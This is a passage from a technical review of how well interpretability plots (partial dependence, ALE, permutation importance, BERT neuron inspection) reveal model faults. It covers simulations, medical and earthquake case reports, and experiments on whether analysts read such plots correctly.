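| Sine benchmark | independent | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.141 | 0.017 |
| Wave interference | independent | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.104 | 0.015 |

With correlated inputs, the error of partial dependence was 6 times that of ALE at 1,250 cases and 33 times at 10,000. Eight times as much data cut the error of partial dependence by 40% and that of ALE by 89%. A mean squared error of 0.301 corresponds to a typical error of 0.55, which is large for a true curve that is the line $t$, with a standard deviation of 1. With independent inputs, partial dependence was more accurate than ALE at both sample sizes.

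Almost all of the 0.301 is squared bias (0.289), so the 30 datasets led to similar wrong curves. The standard deviation across repetitions was only 0.11. An analyst who retrained the model on resampled data and drew an error band around the average curve would get a narrow band in the wrong place.

Extrapolation is a likely cause of this gap, although Heiß and colleagues mention it only as a known weakness of partial dependence. Real cases with $x_1=-2$ have an $x_2$ near −1.8, and the formula gives about 3.2 for them. Partial dependence also averages over combinations such as $x_1=-2$ and $x_2=1$, where the formula gives −3.5. Almost no training outcome is that low, and boosted trees rarely predict far outside the range of their training outcomes, so the predictions in this empty region are much too high.

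The tuned additive model had to extrapolate into the same corner, but its partial dependence error was only 0.009 at 1,250 cases and 0.002 at 10,000. Its smooth pieces continue the pattern beyond the data, and the true formula happens to be a sum of such pieces. If the true formula had bent sharply in the empty corner, the additive model would have missed the bend too. ALE did not help the additive model at 1,250 cases, where the ALE error on unseen cases was 0.015.

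An analyst can't assume that the model with the best test score also has the most accurate curves. The overfitted trees predicted new cases worse than the tuned ones, but with 10,000 cases of the correlated formula, their partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was closer to the truth, with an error of 0.103 compared with 0.180. Their curve for $x_2$ was further from the truth, with an error of 0.270 compared with 0.123.

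### Which cases to draw the curve from

Practitioners disagree about whether to draw these curves from training data or holdout data. In theory, using holdout data removes the estimation bias from partial dependence. But holding out a fifth of 1,250 cases gives only 250 for the plot, or about 2.5 per interval for an ALE curve with 100 intervals. For the tuned trees and the correlated formula, the ALE error for $x_1$ was 0.016 with training data and 0.047 with holdout data.

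Heiß and colleagues found that reusing the training data added a negligible bias, even for overfitted models, and that the number of cases mattered much more. They consider training data safe and often preferable, but they also recommend cross-validation, especially for models that may overfit. In their version, an analyst trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, draws each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves. For the overfitted trees, this reduced the variance of the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ from 0.082 with the training data to 0.051.

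Cross-validation is less suitable for checking a particular model, because it averages the curves of five models instead of showing the curve of the one in use. It also does little to reduce bias. For the tuned trees with 1,250 correlated cases, the partial dependence error was 0.281 with training data, 0.301 with holdout data and 0.295 with cross-validation.

### Shuffling a correlated input

Curves that are wrong outside the data can also distort rankings of the inputs. *Permutation importance* measures how much a model's errors grow when an analyst shuffles the values of one input among the cases. In terms of slices, shuffling moves each case along its own individual curve to a value taken from another case. If $\pi(i)$ is the case that supplies the new value for case $i$, the importance of input $j$ is

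$$\sum_i\Big[\big(y_i-s_j(x_j^{(\pi(i))};x^{(i)})\big)^2-\big(y_i-f(x^{(i)})\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the actual outcome. When inputs are correlated, many of these moves end in an empty region.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Each input was uniform between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were related to each other. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 cases at a time.

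For a linear function, the average permutation importance of an input is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance. It doesn't depend on correlation between the inputs, so the correct ranking follows the size of the coefficients. All three types of model recovered this ranking when the inputs were independent.

With a correlation of 0.9, linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly, but the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the three other inputs with the same coefficient. They often ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_9$ too, although its coefficient is 1.2. When they did, they overstated the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ relative to $x_9$ by at least 44%, since $1.2^2=1.44$.

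In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important input. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. Large samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, their average rank fell as the sample grew and never went below 5. An analyst who repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked input could therefore keep both correlated inputs and discard stronger ones.

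Hooker and colleagues attribute the distortion to extrapolation, and a smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, random forests trained on 200 cases correctly made predictions that did not change with $x_2$. In the corners without data, their predictions changed with both inputs, so $x_2$ seemed to matter. Individual curves followed the true relationship fairly well near the data but could be very different elsewhere.

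The neural networks failed in another way, because the standard deviation between 100 trained networks grew quickly with distance from the data. Any one network's individual curves could therefore swing widely far from the data. An analyst can see this disagreement by training several networks. The forests' error is harder to notice because forests trained on similar data tend to blend the two inputs in the same way.

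### What retraining changes

Hooker and colleagues recommend measures that don't require the model to predict far from its data. One replaces an input with random values that are plausible given the case's other inputs. Another removes the input, trains a new model without it, and records how much accuracy drops. A third shuffles the input before training the new model. Ideally, the researchers would draw plausible replacement values and then retrain the model.

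These measures avoid extrapolation, but they define importance differently. In the ten-input simulation, only about a fifth of the variance of $x_1$ remains once $x_2$ is known, so the importance of $x_1$ is proportional to $1^2\times0.2=0.2$. The input $x_7$ has a coefficient of 0.5 and is uncorrelated with the others, so its importance is proportional to $0.5^2=0.25$. Permutation importance ranks $x_1$ too high, but these measures rank it below $x_7$, which has half its coefficient, because $x_2$ can largely replace $x_1$.

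That is the right ranking for someone deciding which measurements to stop collecting. It is less useful for finding faults in an existing model, because retraining produces a different one. If the lender's model reacts strangely to income, we learn little about why by training a new model without income. Hooker and colleagues distinguish their aim, which is to learn about the process behind the data, from that of an audit, which is to describe the behaviour of a fixed model.

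In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose two importance measures and a restricted design for ALE plots. They report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation in theory and in numerical tests.

### Failures that an average error can hide

None of these simulations used more than ten inputs, and most of the formulas were smooth. The errors are also averages over a whole curve, so rare failures barely affect them. For example, the 60-point failure from the previous section would give an otherwise perfect partial dependence curve a mean squared error of only 0.0003.

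A reader can also misunderstand a curve that has only a small error. With 10,000 cases, the trees' ALE curve for the correlated formula came close to the true one, but a reader could still mistake its bend for a curved response to $x_1$. Simulations without human readers can't measure how often that happens.

### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers also inspect language models through low-dimensional views, but they rarely have a formula for the right answer. They can at least check whether an interpretation that fits one collection of texts also fits another.

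*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. A common way to interpret a neuron was to sort many sentences by its activation and look for a pattern in the top ten. In this report's terms, this is a projection, because it keeps one number per sentence and drops the other 767.

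The researchers sorted 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events and began with a date, and in the novels, they described people taking objects out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have formed a clear and probably wrong idea of what the neuron encodes.

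Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Sets for random directions through the 768 dimensions had patterns about as often as sets for neurons (82%), so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role.

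Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, but they differ from one collection to another. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another finding 1.6.

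Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. In all four collections, 1.9% did, which is far more than chance would produce but only about one in 14 of the trends visible in a single collection. It is therefore best to test an interpretation on several datasets, and to do the same for steering, since the results of Braun and colleagues also varied widely between datasets.

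### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

Where the correct answer is known, researchers can test a simplified view of a model more strictly by turning that view into a working model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open, so there is always a right answer.

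The models had two attention layers. At each position, an attention layer compares that position's *query* vector with the *key* vector of each position it can look back to, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. Researchers often plot such vectors in the few dimensions that capture most of their variation. Friedman and colleagues found these dimensions from 1,000 training strings, removed all other dimensions from the second layer's keys and queries, and ran the network with the reduced vectors.

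With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket structures. On strings with new structures, the simplified network often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Even with eight dimensions, it got some of these strings wrong that the original got right, so an inspector who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

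Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made each position take information only from its single best match instead of a weighted mixture. The simplified model was faithful to the original on new structures, but it was slightly more accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original got about 75% right. Someone inspecting only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

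Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested Java and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions matched the full models less closely on the unfamiliar code, and the size of the drop depended on the kind of prediction. The researchers suggest that the gaps are larger when a model must use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than when many local clues point to the same answer.

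Researchers have since disputed what counts as an "illusion". Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the word also applies to methods that explain a network by swapping the part of its activations in a chosen subspace between two inputs. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the reported cases were artefacts of how the method was trained and evaluated. The BERT and bracket results don't depend on that definition, since they compare the same interpretation, or the same simplified network, on different data.

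## Case reports: model faults that people found by looking at slices

People inspecting a real model have to judge its curves by what they already know about the subject, such as that a disease is dangerous or that wet ground is unstable, because they have no known formula to check the curves against. Most published cases in which this exposed a fault come from medicine, and the best known concerns pneumonia.

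### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method, which produced readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset their extra risk. A hospital that relied on this prediction to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

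The researchers knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could simply change the weight for asthma.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died, and has 46 inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. Their model adds up one curve per input and ten surfaces for pairs of inputs, so 56 plots show the whole model. It was also slightly more accurate than a random forest. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the first as higher risk 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the forest.

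The plot for asthma showed the same lower risk, as did the plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier project had not noticed the problem with the last two. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about this work, explains that the rule-based method had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the researchers noticed those problems only when they looked at the new model.

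The asthma case is therefore weaker evidence for the value of curves than its fame suggests, because another method found the fault first and Caruana and colleagues knew to look for it. Chest pain and lung disease are better evidence, although Caruana and colleagues wanted to investigate both further before changing the model. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the same data that a history of asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. By this estimate, a patient whose risk of death would otherwise be the average 10.9% has a risk of 8.9% with asthma.

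An expert can repair such a model without retraining it, by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting asthma from the data and training a new model would be less reliable, because the curves for correlated inputs, such as wheezing, could then include part of asthma's effect.

Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed the fault, because those patients had received the same care. Whether it is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. To judge the asthma curve, a reader therefore had to know that asthma is dangerous, how hospitals treat it, and what the model was for.

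### Jumps and reversals at treatment thresholds

Without treatment, a patient's risk should change smoothly as a blood test result gets worse. But doctors often start a treatment when the result passes a round number, so patients just beyond that number may do better than patients just short of it. Lengerich and colleagues looked for this effect in three intensive care datasets collected at one hospital over about three decades.

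In all three, the risk of death rose when blood sodium passed 145 milliequivalents per litre but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. For creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, risk in the newest dataset was highest at moderately raised levels, between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, and fell sharply above that. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to treat first could put some of its sickest patients behind healthier ones.

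Lengerich and colleagues looked for these patterns both by eye and with two automated tests. The first test replaces each jump in a curve with a short sloping line and measures how much worse the new curve fits the patients' outcomes. The second finds places where a curve changes direction and keeps only the peaks, because a dip usually marks the healthy range. They built the curves from boosted trees because smoother models tend to blur jumps.

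Lengerich and colleagues also checked their explanation against treatment records. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium, and use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. These patterns support the explanation, but the researchers say that proving it would require prospective studies. They also warn that some jumps may come from sparse data.

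Other reports offer explanations without such a check. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a curve for systolic blood pressure with jumps at 175, 200 and 225, and attributes them to treatments that doctors probably start at those levels. Caruana and colleagues suggest that a jump in pneumonia risk at age 67 may reflect retirement, but are unsure whether another at 86 is real. People can easily think of a plausible reason for a jump after seeing it, so the reason needs separate evidence.

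### Spikes and gaps left by missing values

Hospitals don't run every test on every patient, but most models need a number for each input, so analysts often fill the gaps with the average of the recorded values. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affected a model of deaths in intensive care. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. A low ratio is dangerous, and the model's curve of predicted risk fell as the ratio rose, as expected, but it also had a narrow, deep dip at about 323.

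Doctors tend to skip this test when a patient's lungs seem healthy, and 60% of patients had no recorded value. Someone had filled in the missing values with the average of the others, 323.6, well below the healthy level of about 1,000. The model therefore gave a low risk at that value, which was correct for most patients there but wrong for any whose lungs really were that bad. Redrawing the curve can't fix this, because no single risk is right for both groups. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, before training.

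In the pneumonia data, heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, a range that includes every normal rate. The zeros apparently stood for rates that the hospitals considered normal and left out. The model's curve was flat across the empty range, at 0.22 log-odds, compared with −0.04 at zero. If a hospital started to record normal heart rates, the model would predict about 30% higher odds of dying for a patient with a rate of 70 than for the same patient with a missing rate.

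The model failed in a region where it had to extrapolate, and the curve revealed the failure because the missing data covered a range of a single input. Previous users of the data had not noticed the gap. Caruana and colleagues found it when they investigated the curve's odd shape.

Such faults are easier to recognise if the plot also shows how many cases have each value. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing these counts directly below the partial dependence curve, so that health professionals can spot the effects of filled-in values. Experts consulted for the study warned that readers who don't know enough about AI may struggle to relate the counts to the curve.

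### Prostate cancer and earthquakes

Researchers outside this group reported two recent cases. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a prostate cancer model trained on 68,345 cases. Its partial dependence curves for tumour stage, PSA (a blood marker) and a grade of cell abnormality rose and fell in ways that contradicted clinicians' experience. Some of these patterns occurred in ranges with plenty of data, so sparse data can't explain them all. The researchers trained a second model under constraints that prevented these patterns, and it was just as accurate.

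In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) built a model to predict where the ground would slide sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. This sliding happens when shaking turns wet soil almost liquid. They used data from 7,291 sites. The model had a curve for each of its five inputs and a surface for each of the ten pairs of inputs.

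The curve for groundwater depth indicated that water less than 0.7 metres below the surface made sliding less likely. Engineers expect the opposite, because shallow groundwater soaks more of the soil. One of the surfaces had a similar fault, halving the predicted odds of sliding where groundwater was shallow and shaking was strong. Hsiao and colleagues traced both faults to a few unusual sites. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and two of them had slid, compared with 42% of all sites. Shallow water and strong shaking occurred together at 35 sites, of which two had slid. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the data, such as soil type, had protected these places.

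The researchers redrew the faulty parts of the model, which reduced its accuracy by 4–5%. The repair may still be right, because the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training data and probably shared the same missing factor. But the repair is supported only by engineering knowledge, as no outcomes from other earthquakes confirm it.

### Which faults the readers caught

| Fault | Reported by | Inputs involved | Source of the curve | What the reader had to know |
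|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | Caruana and colleagues | 1 | Additive model with pairs | Asthma is dangerous, and hospitals treat it aggressively |
| Chest pain and lung disease lower it | Caruana and colleagues | 1 each | Additive model with pairs | The same for these conditions |
| No data for normal heart rates | Caruana and colleagues | 1 | Additive model with pairs | The normal range, and the meaning of zero |
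| Dip at the average P/F ratio | Chen and colleagues | 1 | Additive model | The healthy level, and how analysts filled the gaps |
| Risk falls at extreme sodium and creatinine | Lengerich and colleagues | 1 each | Additive model | Extreme values are dangerous, and when treatment starts |
| Shallow groundwater prevents sliding | Hsiao and colleagues | 1 | Additive model with pairs | How wet soil behaves |
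| Shallow groundwater with strong shaking prevents sliding | Hsiao and colleagues | 2 | Additive model with pairs | The same, and the effect of shaking |
| Reversals for stage, PSA and cell grade | *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* | 1 each | Partial dependence | How these signs relate to the disease |

Seven of the eight rows concern faults in a single input, and the eighth involves two. Every input has a familiar meaning, and the person reading the slice had firm expectations about the direction or smoothness of its effect.

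This pattern doesn't show that real faults seldom involve several inputs, because nearly all of these models were additive by design, apart from terms for pairs, and couldn't represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once. The pneumonia model included only ten of 1,035 possible pairs. Leaving out an interaction can make such a model wrong, yet its curves may look ordinary.

Most of these faults come from gaps in the data, such as unrecorded treatment, missing values or an unmeasured soil type, so any accurate model trained on the same data would probably learn them. The pneumonia researchers used this reasoning in the 1990s to conclude from one readable rule that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. An additive model can therefore help check the data even if an organisation plans to use a different model, but it won't reveal faults that arise from the other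 model's interactions.

Curves are harder to check when the inputs have no familiar meaning. Nobody knows, for example, what the curve for a single pixel should look like. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect storm clouds that rise unusually high in satellite images. They first condensed the images into a few meaningful numbers, such as measures of cloud texture, and trained an additive model with pairwise terms on these numbers. They could then compare the model's curves with how experts identify such clouds and edit the curves where they differed. The model was less accurate than more complex ones.

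A model can have too many inputs to inspect, even when each has a name. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and looking at each term's plot for half a minute would have taken 37 hours. They instead discussed the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients.

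### Faults that readers missed

Chen and colleagues report a probable fault that they missed when inspecting the curves by eye. They wrote a program that measures how sharply each curve bends at every point and flags the most extreme 5% or so. If a flagged point lies at the input's average, the likely cause is missing values that were filled in with the average. The program flagged four of the 13 inputs in the intensive care data, including heart rate, whose plotted curve had a spike that the researchers had overlooked. They describe the spike only as potentially harmful.

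More advanced ways of filling in missing values can make the problem harder to see. Two popular methods estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements. For the P/F ratio, their estimates were mostly too low, which distorted the curve over a wide range. Chen and colleagues showed this by drawing separate curves for recorded and filled-in values.

A curve can also fail to show how a model behaves. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* could not rebuild the predictions of a support vector machine, a flexible type of classifier, from its partial dependence curves. The test shows that the curves misrepresented the model, but it doesn't identify any wrong prediction.

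Clinicians can look for faults that involve several inputs by judging groups of patients instead of curves. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), a program produced rules that each described a group by several inputs, such as low consciousness combined with two abnormal blood tests. Clinicians estimated how dangerous each group's condition was, and the researchers compared their ranking with the actual death rates. Large disagreements pointed to hidden causes, including the use of breathing tubes. Of the patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of patients with severely reduced consciousness and no tube. Curves might have revealed this too, but ordinary plots can't display the combinations of three inputs that the clinicians could assess.

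None of these reports describes the most worrying kind of missed fault, in which people inspect a model's curves, approve the model, and later discover that it fails when several inputs take particular values together.

### How companies inspect models

Published cases come mainly from researchers who set out to study curves. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) covers ordinary work through interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport.

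Model builders described three main ways of inspecting their models. They run test cases for which they know how the model should behave, and search for unusual cases where it might go wrong. They rank the inputs by importance and ask whether the ranking is plausible. They also compare several versions of a model, usually without an established method. Hong and colleagues call the people who look for problems "model breakers". They are often doctors, business analysts or auditors who know the subject but may know little about machine learning. Builders said that communicating with them was difficult.

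Some builders constrain their models to prevent suspicious curves instead of looking for them. One practitioner described a team that guaranteed higher grades and test scores would never count against an applicant. But the practitioner said that when such a constraint badly hurts accuracy, the available tools don't help much in finding out why. The expectation behind a constraint may also be wrong. Another practitioner called clients' firm but false beliefs about their business "superstition".

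Many interviewees said problems came up after a model was in use, sometimes because the world had changed or because of a bug elsewhere in the software. Hong and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and spoke mostly to data scientists, so the study can't show how common these practices are.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of field studies, reports that practitioners now use inspection tools in their daily work and often adapt the attribution methods SHAP and LIME to highlight what their audience cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can reveal very little about a slice. The review also finds that practitioners still need more help to use these tools appropriately.

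*Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, about a fifth of them from industry. Eighteen used models that people can read directly, and nine used only such models. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some of those nine said that the model was interpretable by design. Such a design is a good reason to trust that a curve shows what the model computes, but the asthma curve also showed what its model computed, and that model was faulty.

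### Why case reports give no detection rate

We can't calculate how often inspectors catch faults from case reports alone, because the reports don't include the number of faults missed. Suppose 100 models each have a fault, and inspectors find 90 of the faults by looking at curves and publish one in ten of those, which makes nine case reports. If 1,000 models each had a fault and inspectors found 90, there would still be nine reports, but the detection rate would be 9% instead of 90%.

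Faults that inspectors miss are unlikely to be published. The inspector doesn't know there is anything to report, and a company that discovers the fault later has little reason to publicise it. Papers also seldom report curves that looked wrong but turned out to be right, so the rate of false alarms is also unknown.

Systematic studies can also omit failures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* excluded the dataset with the badly described support vector machine because that result dominated every average that included it. The paper acknowledges that the exclusion removed evidence for its own argument that partial dependence fails when inputs depend on each other.

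The cases are also not all independent. Caruana is an author of three of the five works in the table, and all three use the pneumonia data. The cases show that real models have such faults and that an informed reader can find them on a curve. To estimate how often readers succeed, experimenters need models with known faults, so they plant faults on purpose.

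## Experiments with people: do analysts read the curves correctly?

Filling in missing values with the average left a narrow dip in the curve for the P/F ratio. Similarly, if missing ages are replaced with the average, 38, and the people whose ages were missing all have high incomes, the model's age curve will have a spike at 38. There are three ways an inspector could look at this curve and still approve the faulty model.

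The inspector may misread the axes, for example by mistaking the height of the curve for the number of people of each age. They may read the plot correctly but suspect nothing, because 38 seems a plausible age to be earning well. Or they may suspect a fault and approve the model anyway. Better labels could prevent the first error but not the third.

### A spike that most data scientists accepted

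Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, put this spike in a model to test whether people would notice it. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems that come up in their work, then built six such problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. They created the spike by changing the age to 38 for 10% of the people above that threshold.

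Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model in a notebook and answered questions about them. Six used InterpretML, which fits an additive model and plots one curve per input. The other five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. Both groups also had a bar chart that ranked the inputs by importance and a chart that broke down single predictions.

InterpretML's curves are slices, each shifted up or down by a constant. SHAP's dependence plots look similar but are not slices. They show one dot per case, and the dot's height is SHAP's attribution to the input, which also depends on how the model behaves far from that case.

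| Planted problem | Question to the participants | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Ages changed to 38 | How does age relate to income? | 4 of 11 |
| Three names for federal employees | How does type of employer relate to income? | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as a category and as a number | How does each relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | How do hours relate to income? | 3 of 11 |
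| Data from 1994 | Would the model work today? | 10 of 11 |
| Only 20 wrong predictions to learn from | How could the model be improved? | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average (the counts in the table give 2.6). This average makes the plots look more useful than they were, because participants could question whether data from 1994 still apply, or whether 20 cases are enough to improve a model, without looking at a curve. For the other four problems, the 11 participants made 11 of 44 possible detections, or 25%.

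The conditions were also favourable, because each question directed participants to the input with the problem and the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more tests. An inspector with dozens of plots and no guidance would probably notice less. But the sample was small. If 4 of 11 people notice a spike, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 11% to 69%.

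The participants were still confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of what the plots showed at 5.0.

Some of their comments clearly show that they read the plots correctly and suspected nothing. One InterpretML user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user checked the plot by running a statistical test on the ages. The test was bound to match the plot because it used the same altered data, but the user then reported the highest possible confidence.

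### What the vertical axis means

To reach more people, Kaur and colleagues turned the task into an online survey, using the same data, models and tools. They analysed the answers of 197 people with experience in machine learning, who took about 44 minutes on average.

Near the end, participants had to describe what each axis showed. For the score axis of the curves and dependence plots, 1.9% gave an accurate description and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% repeated the axis title, and 47.6% showed no understanding of the axis. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the actual outcomes.

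The axis shows how much the input adds to the model's prediction, measured in log-odds for the InterpretML curves. A score of 1 multiplies the odds of a high income by 2.7, which raises a 20% chance to 40%. A reader who mistook the score for a probability would think a high income was certain.

This mistake matters less for noticing a fault than for judging its size. The spike at 38 stands out whatever the units are, and a curve that falls when it should rise looks wrong on any scale. A participant who could not define the axis might still have caught the planted fault, so the 1.9% figure doesn't mean the curves were useless to everyone else. The figure also combines results for slices and for SHAP's dependence plots, and InterpretML users answered the survey's multiple-choice questions about the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users.

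### Doubts that did not stop approval

The survey also tested whether people would object to nonsensical plots. Kaur and colleagues showed about half of the participants the normal plots. For the rest, they rearranged the input names in the importance chart and in the breakdowns of single predictions, so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

Participants who saw the rearranged charts were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining 67.5% favoured using it.

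This is the best evidence that people suspect a fault and approve anyway, but it is indirect. It compares group averages, so it doesn't show how many individuals had doubts but approved anyway, and few participants stated any suspicion. The survey ratings also had no consequences. And because the researchers rearranged the charts but not the curves, the result provides no evidence about whether people would approve a model after seeing a suspicious slice.

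Participants who favoured using the model often relied on its accuracy figures or their own experience. Some invented stories to explain the charts, including one who was looking at the rearranged version. One participant who objected asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another, with two months of experience in machine learning, worried about the spike because people of that age would soon be older. Others objected because they wanted further tests, which is a sound reason to withhold approval even when every curve looks normal.

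In an exploratory analysis, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to use the model. However, one participant with four years of experience reported no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

### Faster and less accurate

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment to test whether people understand a model better with ready-made plots than without. They gave 119 practitioners the census data, again with ages changed to 38, and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. A control group had a model and a notebook but no ready-made plots. Two groups had static plots from InterpretML or SHAP, and two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool.

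| Group | People | Minutes for the questions | Correct answers | Effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 |
| InterpretML plots | 24 | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 |

The two groups with static plots took about a fifth as long as the control group to answer the questions. Their accuracy was 15 and 17 percentage points lower, which means they gave 25% and 28% fewer correct answers. Kaur and colleagues describe them as 17% less accurate, but that figure is a difference in percentage points.

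All four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%, only slightly better than random guessing. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so someone who chose at random would get 40%.

But they weren't choosing at random. Each question had two correct options, one that was simply wrong, and two that were wrong but plausible, either because a chart seemed to support them or because they fitted common beliefs about income. Going by the published counts, the InterpretML group chose the simply wrong option in only 12 of 120 answers, half as many as expected by chance, but chose a plausible wrong one in 55. Kaur and colleagues report that most of these plausible mistakes were the options the charts made most obvious. They explain the result by *satisficing*, settling for the first answer that seems good enough.

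The interactive tools were meant to make people think harder. People who used them reported more effort and asked for more hints than people who used static plots, but they were no more accurate. Some complained about the number of features and clicks.

The control group could also see curves, because its notebook contained code for computing partial dependence, but participants had to plot the numbers themselves. Many read documentation and wrote their own code. The experiment therefore compares ready-made plots with whatever people produce when they have to do some of the work, and it does not show that curves make people understand models less well. Doing that work may have made the control group more careful, and it took some of their extra time.

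The questions, too, were mostly about other displays. Only one was about a curve, and that curve had the artificial spike. It asked which age range was most likely to have a high income. Another question asked which change to a single input would reverse a prediction. Individual curves show this directly, and both interactive tools could draw them, but the accuracy figures combine all five questions.

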